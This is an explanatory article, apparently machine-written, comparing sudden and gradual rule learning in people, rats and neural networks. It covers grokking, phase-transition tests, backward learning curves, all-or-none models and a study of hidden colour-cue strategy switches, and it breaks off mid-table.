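# Abrupt and gradual learning of task rules in people and neural networks

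## What it means to learn a rule suddenly

In sudden rule learning, a learner performs at chance for a long time and then, over a much shorter time, comes to answer almost everything correctly. Researchers have recorded this both in people who sort pictures into categories and in artificial neural networks, the programs behind modern AI systems. It matters for the safety of these systems because developers track a model's training partly through its scores, and they may have little warning of a new ability if a score stays flat and then jumps.

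Suppose a learner sees an item on every trial, such as a striped patch, puts it in one of two categories and finds out whether the choice was right. For 900 trials the learner guesses and gets about 50% correct. Over the next 30 trials accuracy climbs to 95%, and it stays there. The learner has found a rule, which is a short condition that gives the right answer for every item of the task, including items never seen before. An example is "Patches with thick stripes belong in category A". A memorised list of 900 patches and their categories doesn't count as a rule, because it gives no answer for patch 901.

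A training curve plots a score or error against the amount of training, and two numbers describe the shape of this one. The delay is the time from when the learner could first have learned the rule to the middle of the rise in performance. The rise time is the time performance takes to go from 10% to 90% of its total improvement. This learner improves from 50% to 95% correct, so its rise time is the time it takes to go from 54.5% to 90.5%. If accuracy climbs in a straight line, the rise time is 24 trials and the delay is 915. A rise is abrupt when its rise time is short compared with its delay, and here the rise time is less than 3% of the delay.

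A learner who starts improving after 900 trials and takes another 900 to improve has a long delay but no abrupt rise, so it helps to measure delay and abruptness separately. *Measuring Sharpness in Grokking* (2024) does this for neural networks by fitting the same type of curve to jumps in training and test accuracy. Its stated reason is that earlier work had studied the delay closely but the abruptness hardly at all.

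### Two kinds of experiment

In a category-learning experiment, a participant sees one item at a time, answers "A" or "B", and gets feedback, without being told the rule. Smith and Ell (2015), in *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, analysed one such experiment, with striped patches that differed in the width and tilt of their bars. They scored the answers in blocks of six trials and set the criterion for learning at five correct out of six (83%). Someone guessing would meet that criterion in about 11% of blocks, so one good block is weak evidence of learning, and Smith and Ell looked for the start of a long run of good blocks. In a second experiment they analysed, participants learned a similar rule from a summary of their results at the end of each block instead of feedback after every answer. In both experiments, people went from near-chance to near-perfect accuracy between one block and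 the next.

A neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, that start at random values. Training changes them. A computer runs a batch of training items through the network and calculates the loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the targets. It then works out the slope of the loss for each weight, meaning how much the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. Gradient descent moves each weight a short way in the direction that lowers the loss:

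new weight = old weight − η × slope

The learning rate η is a small number, and the procedure repeats thousands or millions of times. Researchers keep some items, called test items, out of training to find out whether what the network has learned extends beyond the items it trained on.

A learner can fit every training item without learning the rule. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives an example with modular addition, in which totals wrap around as on a clock. On a clock with the numbers 0 to 4, a total of 5 becomes 0. Suppose the training items are 1 + 2 = 3, 1 + 4 = 0 and 3 + 4 = 2. A lookup table with those three answers has zero loss on them, and so does a network that has learned to add around the clock. Only the network gives the right answer, 1, for the unseen item 2 + 4.

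Since the training loss is the same for both, other pressures can determine which one the network learns. One is regularisation, a penalty in training that pushes the weights towards zero. The most common form, weight decay, shrinks every weight by a fixed fraction at each step. Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on modular addition with a learning rate of 0.0005 and a weight decay of 1.0. These settings shrink every weight by 0.05% per step, so a weight that did nothing to reduce the loss would lose about 40% of its size in 1,000 steps. They trained the networks for up to 40,000 steps and took measurements every 25. Researchers can examine the weights as well as the score in a checkpoint, a copy of the network saved at one moment of its training, but psychologists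 have no equivalent for people.

Large language models go through several stages of such training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task repeatedly, and training makes the attempts that received a high reward more likely.

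### Three meanings of "abrupt"

Calling learning abrupt can mean that the learner's behaviour changed fast, that its internal state changed fast, or that the learning process itself works in jumps. The internal state may be a network's weights or whatever in a brain holds a person's current guess. Learning works in jumps when, for example, a person drops one hypothesis and takes up another with nothing in between. A training curve is direct evidence only of a fast change in behaviour, so "abrupt" without qualification is best kept for behaviour.

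The first claim can hold without the others. Imagine a network that starts training by giving the right answer to each test item a probability of 1% and a single wrong answer the remaining 99%. The probability of the right answer rises by one percentage point every 100 steps. The test counts an answer as correct when it is the more probable of the two, so no answer counts as correct until its probability passes 50%, at step 4,900. Suppose the items differ by up to two points either side of the average. Accuracy then stays at 0% until about step 4,700 and rises to 100% over the next 400 steps, although the network has changed at a constant rate throughout and will continue to do so for another 4,700 steps.

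Zhao states the general result that if a score rises smoothly and a test shows only whether it has passed a threshold, the test result jumps when the score crosses that threshold. This matters for grokking, in which a network generalises to unseen items long after it has fitted its training items. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2025) points to findings that grokking often looks striking because it is measured by accuracy, and that plots of the loss are less remarkable.

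But plotting the loss does not always remove the jump. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained a one-layer transformer to read 16 numbers and output the sum of each neighbouring pair, modulo 17. Every step used 256 freshly drawn sequences, so the network had no fixed set of items to memorise. The loss still plateaued and then dropped suddenly, and accuracy jumped at the same time. They also examined the network's attention, which determines how much each output draws on each earlier item. Ideally, each sum should draw on the two numbers that go into it. The share of all attention that fell on these ideal positions rose gradually from near 0 to near 0.8. Between steps 50 and 150, it climbed noticeably while the loss barely moved.

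Hidden progress is change inside a learner that brings it closer to learning a rule while its scored behaviour stays flat. A progress measure is a quantity computed from a network's internals that tracks this change. Such a quantity might rise without helping the network learn the rule, so Gopalani and Hu tested for this by intervening. When they multiplied the attention on the ideal positions by ten from the start of training, the network reached the solution sooner; when they multiplied it by 0.5 or 0.2, the plateau lasted much longer. When they fixed the attention and embedding weights at their final values and retrained everything else from scratch, the plateau disappeared. Fixing the network's other main layer at its final values left the plateau in place. These results are good evidence that slow learning of attention held the score back. Other internal quantities changed quickly, though.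 The network's representations of different output positions became almost identical early in training and separated later, so whether the internal state changed fast depends on which part of it one measures.

Proofs also show that, in some settings, a network keeps learning while its loss is flat. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) lists such settings and notes that people commonly take a plateau in the loss as a sign that learning has stalled. One setting is sparse parity, a task in which the answer depends on whether the number of inputs switched on, among a few relevant ones, is odd or even. Another is a network learning to imitate a second network.

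A smooth curve can also hide sudden changes. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) places the start of a breakthrough at the point of greatest acceleration, where the gain over the next stretch of training most exceeds the gain over the previous one. A breakthrough counts as hidden when a group of items reaches this point after the overall loss has flattened.

The third claim, that the process itself jumps, is the hardest to establish. Smith and Ell make it for people: "Humans descend no gradient in rule-based tasks." Sudden behaviour alone could not support this, since gradient descent can also produce it through many small adjustments. In some models of animal conditioning, too, the animal accumulates evidence gradually but starts to respond at full strength once the evidence passes a threshold. Smith and Ell instead rely on simulations in which existing gradual models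 of category learning failed to reproduce the human jump. This is evidence against those models, but a different gradual model might succeed.

### What a phase transition would be

Machine-learning researchers often call a steep training curve a phase transition. In physics the term means a change of state that becomes perfectly sharp as a system grows. For example, a magnet loses its magnetism when its temperature passes a critical point. In a small sample the loss spreads over a range of temperatures, which narrows as the sample grows and would shrink to a single temperature in an infinitely large one. Zhao sets out the corresponding formula for networks. Let s be the size of the system, λ the quantity that the experimenter varies and λ_c its critical value. Near the critical value, and leaving out smaller corrections, the measured quantity depends only on (λ − λ_c) × s^(1/ν), where ν is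 a constant of the system. The width of the transition is therefore proportional to s^(−1/ν). If ν is 1, a system ten times as large has a transition one-tenth as wide.

To show a phase transition in a network, a researcher therefore needs something to serve as size and a measured quantity that is low in one state and high in the other, which physicists call an order parameter. The order parameter must change more sharply as size grows, so one curve from one network cannot show a phase transition, however steep it is.

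Bi and colleagues carried out such a test. They used p, the count of numbers on the clock in modular addition, as the measure of size and kept the network the same. Their order parameter compares the variation in the network's internal activity along its five strongest directions with the variation along all the others. They varied the share of the addition table that the network trained on, and repeated each condition from 50 random starts. As p grew, the change from diffuse to concentrated activity narrowed around a common training share, about 39% in a sweep of 13 primes and about 42% in a closer look at six primes up to 397. The peak in the differences between random starts also kept growing with p, as it should in a transition, whereas in a smooth change it would level off. However, they tried only one simple formula for levelling off, and they could not determine whether the transition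 is continuous, like the magnet's, or discontinuous, like freezing.

Their transition occurs as the amount of data varies, and is measured once training has settled. It does not show that progress over training time, the horizontal axis of a training curve, gets sharper in larger systems.

Other attempts differ even in what they count as size. *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (2026) compares networks of eight sizes and reports that a measure of how training updates spread through the weights crosses a critical value as generalisation begins. Bi and colleagues reject network size as the measure because a wider or deeper network is a different kind of model, not just more of the same one. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) covers networks from 0.82 million to 85 million parameters, but uses only three values of weight decay at each size, which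 it acknowledges is too few for the full test. The clearest cases are theoretical. Žunkovič and Ilievski studied two models simple enough to solve exactly, and in both, grokking is a true phase transition to zero test error. The evidence for most networks is weaker, and *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that studies usually apply the term "phase transition" based on isolated measurements.

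### How the time axis changes the picture

Plots of grokking often use a logarithmic time axis because the delay can span several powers of ten. On such an axis, the distance from 100 steps to 1,000 equals the distance from 1,000 to 10,000, which squeezes late events together. Suppose a network's test accuracy begins to climb at step 20,000 and finishes at step 100,000. The climb takes up four-fifths of the plot on an ordinary axis, but only 14% on a logarithmic axis that starts at step 1, where it looks like a sudden leap at the right-hand edge. The opening learner, by contrast, would look abrupt on either axis.

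This point came up in a 2022 exchange on the AI Alignment Forum. Rohin Shah had suggested that a network that finds the general solution becomes confident in it very quickly. Pope (2022), in *Hypothesis*, called the apparent speed "an illusion caused by the log scale". Shah conceded that his suggestion was too simple, but still found the speed striking, because a network that already gets its training items right receives only tiny corrections. Tom Lieberum then posted results from a small modular-addition network on a linear axis. The network fitted all its training items by step 500, while its test accuracy rose from about step 300 to step 2,000. On those figures, the rise took longer than the memorisation and was not abrupt. Shah suspected that the early part of the rise came from learning something easier, that a + b equals b + a, which would leave a shorter rise for the rest of the rule.

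### Watching only the curve

Through trial 899, the learner in the opening example has a flat curve at 50%, as would a learner who was never going to find the rule. Widely spaced tests can also hide how quickly the learner improved. An observer who tested the learner every 100 trials would record 50% at trial 900 and 95% at trial 1,000, with no scores in between.

Any earlier sign would have to come from a finer score, such as the probability of the right answer, or from inside the learner. *Awakening of the Buddha* (2026) argues for tracking internal structure alongside the loss, because a network can learn the directions in its input that matter for a task before its predictions use them effectively. But Gopalani and Hu could measure attention to the right positions only because they already knew the solution, which a developer watching for an ability that no model has yet shown would not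 know. The practical question is whether someone who sees only a training curve could tell in advance that a rise is coming, and how soon.

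## People learning a category rule: from guessing to near-perfect within a few trials

Psychologists have argued since at least the 1950s about whether people learn suddenly, and much of the argument concerns how to plot the data. The clearest evidence for sudden learning comes from the two experiments that Smith and Ell reanalysed.

In one of them, people and macaque monkeys sorted the striped patches into categories separated by a cut-off on either bar width or tilt. In the other, people sorted rectangles that differed in size and in the density of lit pixels inside them. They learned the rule easily even though feedback came only at the end of each block, which could mean that people hold a candidate rule in mind until they get feedback.

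Participants sorting the patches averaged 56% correct before they reached the criterion of five correct out of six, and 97% afterwards. For the rectangles, the averages were 55% and 96%. Accuracy rose by 41 percentage points in both tasks, and nearly all of that rise (40 points for the patches and 38 for the rectangles) came between one six-trial block and the next. The rise can therefore hardly have taken more than a dozen trials.

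### How a group average hides a jump

Researchers usually plot a forward learning curve, which shows the average score of all learners on each block of trials. This curve is misleading when people learn suddenly but at different times. The table gives the percentage correct for five invented learners, who each score 50% until they find the rule and 100% from then on.

| Learner | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 | Block 6 |
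|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 50 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| C | 50 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| D | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| E | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Average | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 100 |

The average rises by ten points a block, but nobody ever scored 60%, 70%, 80% or 90%. Smith and Ell showed the same effect by simulating 50 learners who each jumped from near chance to near-perfect at a random point in 100 blocks. Their forward learning curve also rose smoothly. The psychologist William Estes warned in 1956 that an endless variety of individual curves could produce the same average.

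### The backward learning curve

In 1953, Keith Hayes proposed a remedy, the backward learning curve. The researcher finds the block at which each learner begins a long run of scores at or above the criterion, labels it block 0, and numbers the blocks before it −1, −2 and so on, counting backward. The researcher then averages across learners using the new block numbers. In the table, block 4 becomes block 0 for learner C, and block 6 becomes block 0 for learner E. All five learners then score 50% on block −1 and 100% on block 0, so the average shows the jump each made.

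This method can also create a jump where there was none. Every block in the run has at least five correct answers, and block −1 has at most four, because otherwise the run would have started earlier. If a learner answers 90% of trials correctly throughout, the blocks with four or fewer correct answers average 64%, and the remaining blocks average 93%. A backward curve could therefore show a jump of 29 points even though the learner never improved.

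To find out how much of the human jump came from this selection, Smith and Ell simulated learners with preset true accuracies. They paired 26 levels of accuracy before the switch, from 50% to 75%, with 26 levels after it, from 75% to 100%. They ran each of the 676 simulated learners through 100 blocks 10,000 times, then applied the criterion and averaged the scores before and after it. Simulated learners who scored about 55% before the criterion, as people did, had a true accuracy of about 56%. Those who scored 96% after it had a true accuracy close to 96%.

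The selection does little harm here because learners near chance seldom get five out of six right, and near-perfect learners seldom score lower than that, so the 41-point improvement is real. But every simulated learner switched in a single step, so while the simulation confirms the size of the change, it can't rule out a steep climb over a few trials.

### The all-or-none theory

By the early 1960s, psychologists had a mathematical theory in which learning happens in one step. *A Fundamental Property of All-or-None Models* (Suppes and Ginsberg, 1963) states its two assumptions. Until learning happens, the learner answers correctly with a constant probability p. On each trial, learning happens with a constant probability c, and every answer after that is correct.

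The probability that a learner is still guessing on trial n is (1 − c)^(n−1), so the average accuracy of a large group on that trial is

accuracy on trial n = 1 − (1 − p) × (1 − c)^(n−1)

With p = 0.5 and c = 0.05, this gives 50% on trial 1, 76% on trial 15, 89% on trial 30 and 98% on trial 60. The group curve is therefore smooth even though nobody in this theory improves gradually. A classic theory in which everyone improves gradually gives a curve of the same form.

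The theory also implies that no measurement of the learner could give advance warning of the jump, because there is no progress to measure before it. Since c never changes, a long wait doesn't bring the learner any closer. With c = 0.05, the average wait is 20 trials for a beginner and another 20 for someone who has already been guessing for 500.

The theory assumes that a learner who makes an error has not yet learned the rule, so every answer before the last error must be a guess. Accuracy should not improve over those answers, and a correct answer should be no more likely after a correct answer than after a mistake. Suppes and Ginsberg tested these predictions in seven experiments with children, adults and rats. In one, 48 first-grade children pressed one button if two small sets of items were identical and another if they were not. The group's accuracy across all trials rose, but the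 children's accuracy before their last error stayed at about 80%. That is well above chance, so guessing in the theory's sense can include using a method that already works on most trials.

Across the seven experiments, Suppes and Ginsberg ran 16 tests for a change in accuracy before the last error, and none was statistically significant. They then noticed that averaging by trial number, as they had done, could hide a late improvement. On trial 10, a fast learner may be close to the last error while a slow learner has barely begun, so the average would mix any improvement by the first with early guesses by the second. They therefore divided each learner's trials before the last error into quarters and averaged the first quarters together, then the second quarters, and so on.

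Six of the ten curves drawn this way were not flat. Five- and six-year-olds learning to recognise the numbers 4 and 5 in binary notation went from 62% correct in the first quarter to 82% in the last. In an experiment where students chose between two keys and only the left one was ever rewarded, they chose correctly 45%, 45%, 54% and 79% of the time in the four quarters. Most of the improvement came late, which a steady gradual process would not produce either. Suppes and Ginsberg suggested that these learners had two things to learn and learned each in one step, so accuracy passed through a middle level on its way up. They roughly estimated that the simple theory accounted for two-thirds to three-quarters of the data.

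Slips could produce the same pattern. If a child finds the rule on trial 30 and presses the wrong button by accident on trial 38, the last error falls on trial 38 and the correct answers just before it count as guesses. Suppes and Ginsberg ignored errors made after a long run of correct answers, such as 16 in a row for the children comparing sets, but slips made soon after learning would still count. Their curves therefore show that accuracy rose before the last error in several tasks, but not whether the learners had half-learned the rule or had learned it and still made occasional mistakes.

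### Changing the rule before anyone has found it

A psychological version of the theory explains where the constant c comes from. The learner tries one rule from a pool of possible rules, keeps it while it works, and after an error puts it back before drawing again at random. The chance of drawing the right rule therefore stays the same, and the learner makes no progress by eliminating wrong ones.

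In *Presolution Dimensional Shifts in Concept Identification*, Trabasso and Bower (1966) tested for this lack of memory. Students sorted cards with figures that varied in five ways, including their shape and whether a dot was above or below them. For one group, shape alone determined the category, and for another, the dot's position alone did. A third group could use either, because shape and dot position always agreed.

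For a fourth group, the experimenter changed the rule during the task without telling the students. The first rule might be based on shape. When a student made a second error, the experimenter said "correct" and switched to a rule based on the dot, under which the student's answer was right. After two more errors, the experimenter switched back to the shape rule.

The theory predicts that this task should be easy. A student who draws the shape rule while shape counts has solved the problem. One who draws the dot rule while shape counts will soon make an error, but the experimenter will call that response correct and switch the rule to dot. Either draw therefore leads to the solution, just as it does when shape and dot always agree, so the two groups should make the same number of announced errors before solving the problem.

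Students whose rule kept changing made 6.75 announced errors on average, about the same as the average of the two groups that had only one useful feature. Students who could use either feature throughout averaged 4.14.

Trabasso and Bower concluded that people do remember something. In their revised theory, a learner who makes an error compares the card with the previous one and excludes any feature that can't explain both answers. If two red cards belonged to different categories, for example, the learner excludes colour. After a few more errors the learner forgets this, and colour becomes a candidate again. Changing the rule hurts performance because it can make a feature correct just after the learner has excluded it. Simulated learners who excluded a feature for three further errors made 6.42 errors on average, and those who excluded it for four made 7.28; the students' figure was between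 the two.

Meanwhile, students in the three groups with a fixed rule averaged 52.4% correct before their last error, and the slight upward trend over the ten trials before the solution was not statistically significant. This is evidence that people make hidden progress, shortening their list of candidates while their accuracy stays near chance.

This progress is limited, though, because features return to the list about as fast as others leave it. The chance of solving the problem therefore settles at a somewhat higher level than the original theory allows and then stays roughly constant. Other experiments fit this picture. Marvin Levine gave students between 4 and 60 trials of random feedback before a real rule applied. They learned the rule more slowly than students who had no random trials, but the longer series did no more harm than the shorter ones. In earlier work by Bower and Trabasso,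 swapping the two category names before students had found the rule did not slow them down. It should have done so if they had been gradually building up a link between, say, circles and the first category.

### Rules that fit in a sentence, and categories that do not

Some categories have no rule that people can easily put into words. Suppose a patch belongs to category A when its bar width and its tilt, each measured on a scale from 0 to 100, add up to more than 100. Wide bars and a steep tilt each suggest A, but neither is enough to decide, and few people would think of adding the two measurements. Psychologists usually describe the learning of such categories as gradual. Smith and Ell accept that gradual learning exists and mention two explanations. People may accumulate memories of examples, or a circuit through the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, may slowly link responses to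 groups of similar items.

However, this debate mostly relies on group averages. Smith and Ell counted 84 forward learning curves in just four of its articles. A smooth average doesn't show that any single person learned smoothly, so showing that people learn rules suddenly and other categories gradually requires individual curves for both.

*Comparing methods of category learning* (Morgan and Johansen, 2020) contrasts categories that have a compact rule with categories that require people to memorise exceptions or single items. Participants studied eight cartoon rocket ships, which differed in stripe colour, cone shape and wing size, over 40 rounds. In one task, the rule combined two features, such as "blue stripe with wide wings, or green stripe with narrow wings". Morgan and Johansen fitted an S-shaped curve to each person's scores to measure how many rounds the improvement took from start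 to end.

Only 10% of the people who learned the two-feature rule learned it slowly. The others took 2.2 rounds on average, or about 18 trials. Slow learners were much more common in the tasks that required memorising. When participants described how they had done the task, those who could state a correct rule had learned faster on average than those who reported memorising items.

Of the 58 slow learners across the harder tasks and the two-feature rule, 38 had mastered at least one rocket, answering it correctly in 13 or more consecutive rounds, while still guessing on another. Their overall scores rose slowly because they learned different rockets at different times. The averaging problem therefore arises within one person too, because a person's curve is an average over items and can be smooth even if the person learns each item suddenly. It remains open whether the same holds for categories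 like the one that adds width to tilt, which have too many different items to memorise one by one.

### Individual curves in conditioning and in long practice

Researchers who study animal conditioning have had much the same dispute. In 2004, Randy Gallistel and colleagues argued that the familiar gradual curve of conditioning came from averaging across animals. In records of individual animals from several kinds of experiment, they found that responses appeared more abruptly than a gradual process would suggest.

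Harris (2011), in *The acquisition of conditioned responding*, looked at individual rats and reached a different conclusion. Each rat heard or saw a 30-second signal that ended with a food pellet, 20 times a day for 18 days. Harris counted how often the rat put its head into the food tray during the signal, and fitted each rat's record with a curve flexible enough to match either a sudden step or a slow climb. Among the 22 rats he analysed, responding reached 10% of its final level on trial 24 on average, and then took another 129 trials (range 7 to 357) to reach 90%. One rat barely responded until trial 113 and then needed 109 more trials for the rise, so even a long delay did not mean that the rise was abrupt.

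A simple threshold model fitted the records equally well. In it, the link between signal and food strengthens from the first trial, by less each time, but the rat starts responding only when the link reaches a certain strength. If this model is right, the rat is already learning during the flat stretch at the beginning, and its responding then rises gradually because the link is still getting stronger.

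Averaging learning records without aligning them can make sudden learning look gradual, but Harris also found that alignment, the method meant to reveal sudden learning, can produce a false jump. When he aligned the rats' records at the trial where each rat's responding changed most, the average jumped from one trial to the next. It jumped just as sharply when he aligned artificial records, which he had generated by adding random noise to smooth curves. An algorithm that searches a noisy record for the biggest change tends to pick a chance fluctuation, and aligning these fluctuations produces a step in the average. Smith and Ell's check on their backward curves matters for this reason.

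The rats' gradual learning doesn't contradict the sudden jumps in people's performance, because the tasks differ. Harris's rats had a single signal that always meant food, and no competing rules to search through.

People also differ in how they improve when they practise a skill. According to the Psychonomic Society's *Power Steps to Perfection*, Yoni Donner and Joseph Hardy analysed the records of about 25,000 users of an online training site who had each completed more than 500 trials. One of the four tasks was to list as many words as possible that began with three given letters. The group average followed a smooth curve in every task, but a single smooth curve best described only 14% to 22% of individuals, depending on the task. The others had one or more breaks, where one smooth curve gave way to another. These breaks occur in a skill that the person already has to some degree, and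 they are much weaker discontinuities than a leap from guessing to near-perfect accuracy.

### Trying one strategy after another

Rats can also learn this abruptly if their task contains a hidden rule. Bähner, Popov and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract rule learning promotes cognitive flexibility in complex environments across species*, gave rats two levers, each with a lamp and a loudspeaker above it. On every trial one lamp and one loudspeaker came on, and the rat pressed a lever. Each rat had to find one of eight rules, such as "press the lever under the light", "press the lever away from the clicks", "always press left" or "alternate". In 117 cases of rule learning, the median rise time was a single trial.

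To see what the rats were doing before their scores rose, Bähner and colleagues searched each record for stretches of trials in which the choices matched one simple strategy better than chance and better than any other strategy. While learning a rule, the typical rat used seven of the eight strategies, staying with each for about 14 trials. The method could not assign a strategy to about 36% of trials. Rats also worked through strategies when there was no rule to learn and food came at random, whatever they pressed. A flat score is therefore weak evidence of whether a learner is making progress.

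These strategies also helped explain when a rat learned. A statistical model accounted for about 80% of the variation in when rats learned, based on which rule the rat had to learn, how early it first tried the correct strategy, how often it took up that strategy before settling on it, and how often it went back to strategies that had failed. Rats sometimes found the right strategy and abandoned it, which the original all-or-none theory does not allow for. An observer could use such a record to follow a learner's progress only if they already knew the correct rule.

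Thirty-one adults did a shorter version of the task and learned 58% of the rules. They typically tried six of the eight strategies, each for about 15 trials at a time. They started using the correct strategy around trial 29, but their responses became faster only around trial 51. Bähner and colleagues interpret the faster responses as growing confidence. If so, people began using the right rule well before they trusted it, and even a sudden discovery may involve a period of testing.

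Brain recordings support the idea that strategies exist in the learner and are not just a product of the analysis. Bähner and colleagues recorded from the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, in nine rats, usually from about 34 neurons at once. A computer program could use this activity to identify which of two strategies a rat was using with up to 81% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy was 72.5% in the three seconds before the light and clicks began, when the rat had nothing to respond to yet. In people, recordings of the magnetic fields around the head showed which kind of feature the person was attending to, also with better-than-chance accuracy before the cues appeared. Daniel Durstewitz and colleagues had already reported in 2010 that prefrontal activity in rats changes abruptly when their behaviour does during rule learning.

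In rats, prefrontal activity carried information about the feature that mattered for the current rule before the rats' choices showed any learning. This is the closest equivalent in a brain to examining a network's weights for hidden progress during a plateau. As with the networks, though, the researchers knew which feature to look for.

Bähner and colleagues also compared models of this learning. In the simplest models, the learner gradually works out the value of each lever for every combination of cues and past events, and performance improved slowly. Models produced sudden jumps only if attention limited each choice to one feature at a time. In the model that best predicted behaviour, for all 29 rats and 19 of the 31 people, attention also limited what the learner learned from the outcome. Values within the attended feature still changed in small steps, so gradual learning is compatible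 with sudden changes in behaviour. But the researchers inferred the focus of attention from the learner's behaviour when fitting the models, so the models explain how a shift of attention produces a jump in the score, but not why the shift happens when it does.

### Why two established models missed the jump

Smith and Ell had found the same gap in two influential models of category learning. One of them, ALCOVE, stores every item it has seen and classifies a new one by its similarity to the stored items. It uses gradient descent to adjust how much each feature counts and how strongly each stored item points to a category. Smith and Ell ran it on the striped patches with 8,960 combinations of settings, chosen from the ranges researchers had used to fit human data.

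ALCOVE only seemed to succeed. Its backward learning curve jumped from about 60% to above the criterion, but this was an effect of selection. Smith and Ell showed this by saving the model's state at the end of block −1, switching learning off and running it for another 100 blocks. Its accuracy was already high before the supposed jump, and above 90% with the settings that best fitted the human data from the rectangle task. The model had scored low in that block by chance, like the learner whose accuracy is always 90% but who occasionally scores 64%.

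One of the two parts of COVIS was designed to learn rules. It picks a feature, compares each item with a cut-off on that feature, and switches features if the results are poor. Smith and Ell tested COVIS with 23,040 combinations of settings and got the same result, a large apparent jump and a small real one. COVIS can switch features, but it moves its cut-off by a version of gradient descent, so its accuracy rises gradually as the cut-off approaches the right place. Smith and Ell grant that its accuracy might jump if each feature had only two values, such as red and blue, as in the experiments of the 1960s, because there would then be hardly any cut-off to learn.

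Smith and Ell conclude from these failures that people "descend no gradient" when they learn rules. The simulations show that two leading models lack something people have, and the evidence on strategies suggests that it might be a way to drop one candidate rule and take up another. Smith and Ell acknowledge that later versions of ALCOVE with more elaborate attention might do better, but they still argue that gradual adjustment itself is to blame. However, a very small neural network trained by gradient descent has since switched suddenly, much as people do when looking for a hidden cue.

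## A hidden colour cue, discovered by people and by a very small network

In *Abrupt and spontaneous strategy switches emerge in simple regularised neural networks*, Löwe, Touzo and colleagues (2024) gave 99 people and 99 networks the same task. Both groups first learned a method that worked on most trials. Partway through, a much easier method also started to work, unannounced, and about half of each group suddenly switched to it.

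People saw a cloud of 200 moving dots, all orange or all purple. Some of the dots moved together along a diagonal while the rest moved in other directions. People pressed the left key for one diagonal and the right key for the other, and a happy or sad face then showed whether they were correct. The share of dots moving together set the difficulty, and in the main part of the experiment it ranged from 45%, which was easy to judge, down to 5%, which was nearly impossible. The colour was always easy to see.

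For the first 400 trials the colour was random and only the movement mattered. By the end of this phase participants got 91% of the easiest trials right but only 60% and 63% at the two hardest levels, where they were not improving. From trial 401, orange always went with the left key and purple with the right. Anyone who noticed this could answer every trial correctly, so a large improvement on the hardest trials suggested that a person had begun to use colour. After participants had had 400 trials to discover the rule, the researchers asked what they had noticed, explained the rule and gave them a final 100 trials.

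Only people who had learned the first method well took part in the second phase. Löwe and colleagues required 85% correct on the three easier levels, which ruled out 96 people and left 99. Earlier experiments without this requirement had found similar switches.

### Insight in psychology

Psychologists call a sudden discovery of this kind an insight. *Insight under the learning lens* (Löwe, 2024) traces the research back to Wolfgang Köhler, who studied chimpanzees on Tenerife from 1913 to 1917. One of them, Sultan, gave up jumping for a banana that hung out of reach, paced about, then suddenly seized a box, tipped it towards the banana and climbed up to get the fruit. A few years earlier, Edward Thorndike had watched cats escape from cages with a hidden catch and concluded that animals learn only by trial and error. Köhler objected that the cats could not see how the cages worked and so had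 no chance to show insight.

Later psychologists added the idea of an impasse, a state in which a person cannot think of any way to proceed. On this view, an insight ends the impasse by changing how the person represents the problem. Some researchers also proposed that insight depends on a separate learning process that theories of gradual learning cannot explain.

Löwe and colleagues tested that proposal using only behaviour, leaving aside what an insight feels like. They looked for improvement that was sudden, occurred in only some people, and came after a delay that varied from person to person. Their participants were never at an impasse in the usual sense, because they already had a method that worked and nobody had asked them to look for another. Psychologists disagree about whether an insight requires an impasse.

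### Defining a sudden switch

To measure how suddenly each person improved, Löwe and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to the person's accuracy on the hardest trials:

accuracy at time t = low + (high − low) / (1 + e^(−m × (t − t_s)))

Here "low" is the person's accuracy before colour became useful, "high" is the level the curve rises to, t_s is the midpoint of the rise and m sets how steep the rise is. At the midpoint the slope is m × (high − low) / 4. The person's delay is the time from trial 401 to the midpoint.

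A noisy record can contain a steep rise by chance, as Harris found with rats. Löwe and colleagues therefore ran a control group of 20 people who did the same task, except that colour never became useful, so any steep rise in this group had to be due to chance. After correcting for how well the curve fitted each record, they counted a person in the main group as having switched suddenly only if their slope was steeper than the steepest in the control group. They did the same for networks, with 99 control networks.

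If nobody in the main group had learned anything about colour, each person would have had a 1 in 21 chance of beating all 20 controls, so about five of the 99 people would have passed by luck, but 49 passed. The threshold for networks was stricter because each network had to beat 99 controls. About one network would have passed by luck, but 46 passed.

| | People | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Switched suddenly | 49 of 99 | 46 of 99 |
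| Mean delay (standard deviation) | 130 trials (95) | 175 trials (105) |
| Shortest and longest delay | 0 and 300 trials | 100 and 400 trials |
| Accuracy just before and just after the switch | 62%, 83% | 66%, 86% |
| Accuracy before colour was useful: later switchers, others | 59%, 62% | 58%, 64% |
| Accuracy once colour was useful: switchers, others | 83%, 66% | 83%, 64% |

The accuracies are for the hard trials, and "just before" and "just after" refer to the 50 trials on either side of the midpoint. Among people who switched, the average response time also fell across the switch, from 972 to 819 milliseconds, even though the classification did not use response times.

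The curves cannot show exactly how long the rise took, because each point averages 15 of the hardest trials, which are spread over about 50 trials of the task. Löwe and colleagues averaged this many to get a stable fit. In trial-by-trial plots, the change often took only a few trials. This is short compared with the average delay of 130 trials, so the typical switch was abrupt in the sense used here.

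Two further experiments checked whether something in the design had prompted people to switch. In one, the hardest trials had no consistent movement, and the only feedback people got was their average score at the end of each block. Löwe reports that 6 of 29 participants still switched suddenly. In the other, the two hardest levels did not appear until the sixth block, and people ended up as accurate on the hardest trials (89%) as people who had seen them from the start. Switching therefore required neither feedback after each answer nor a long run of frustrating trials.

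### What people said afterwards

Before explaining the rule, the researchers asked participants whether they had used colour to choose their answers, and 57 of the 99 said that they had. The answers only partly match the classification by steepness:

| | Said they used colour | Said they did not |
|---|---|---|
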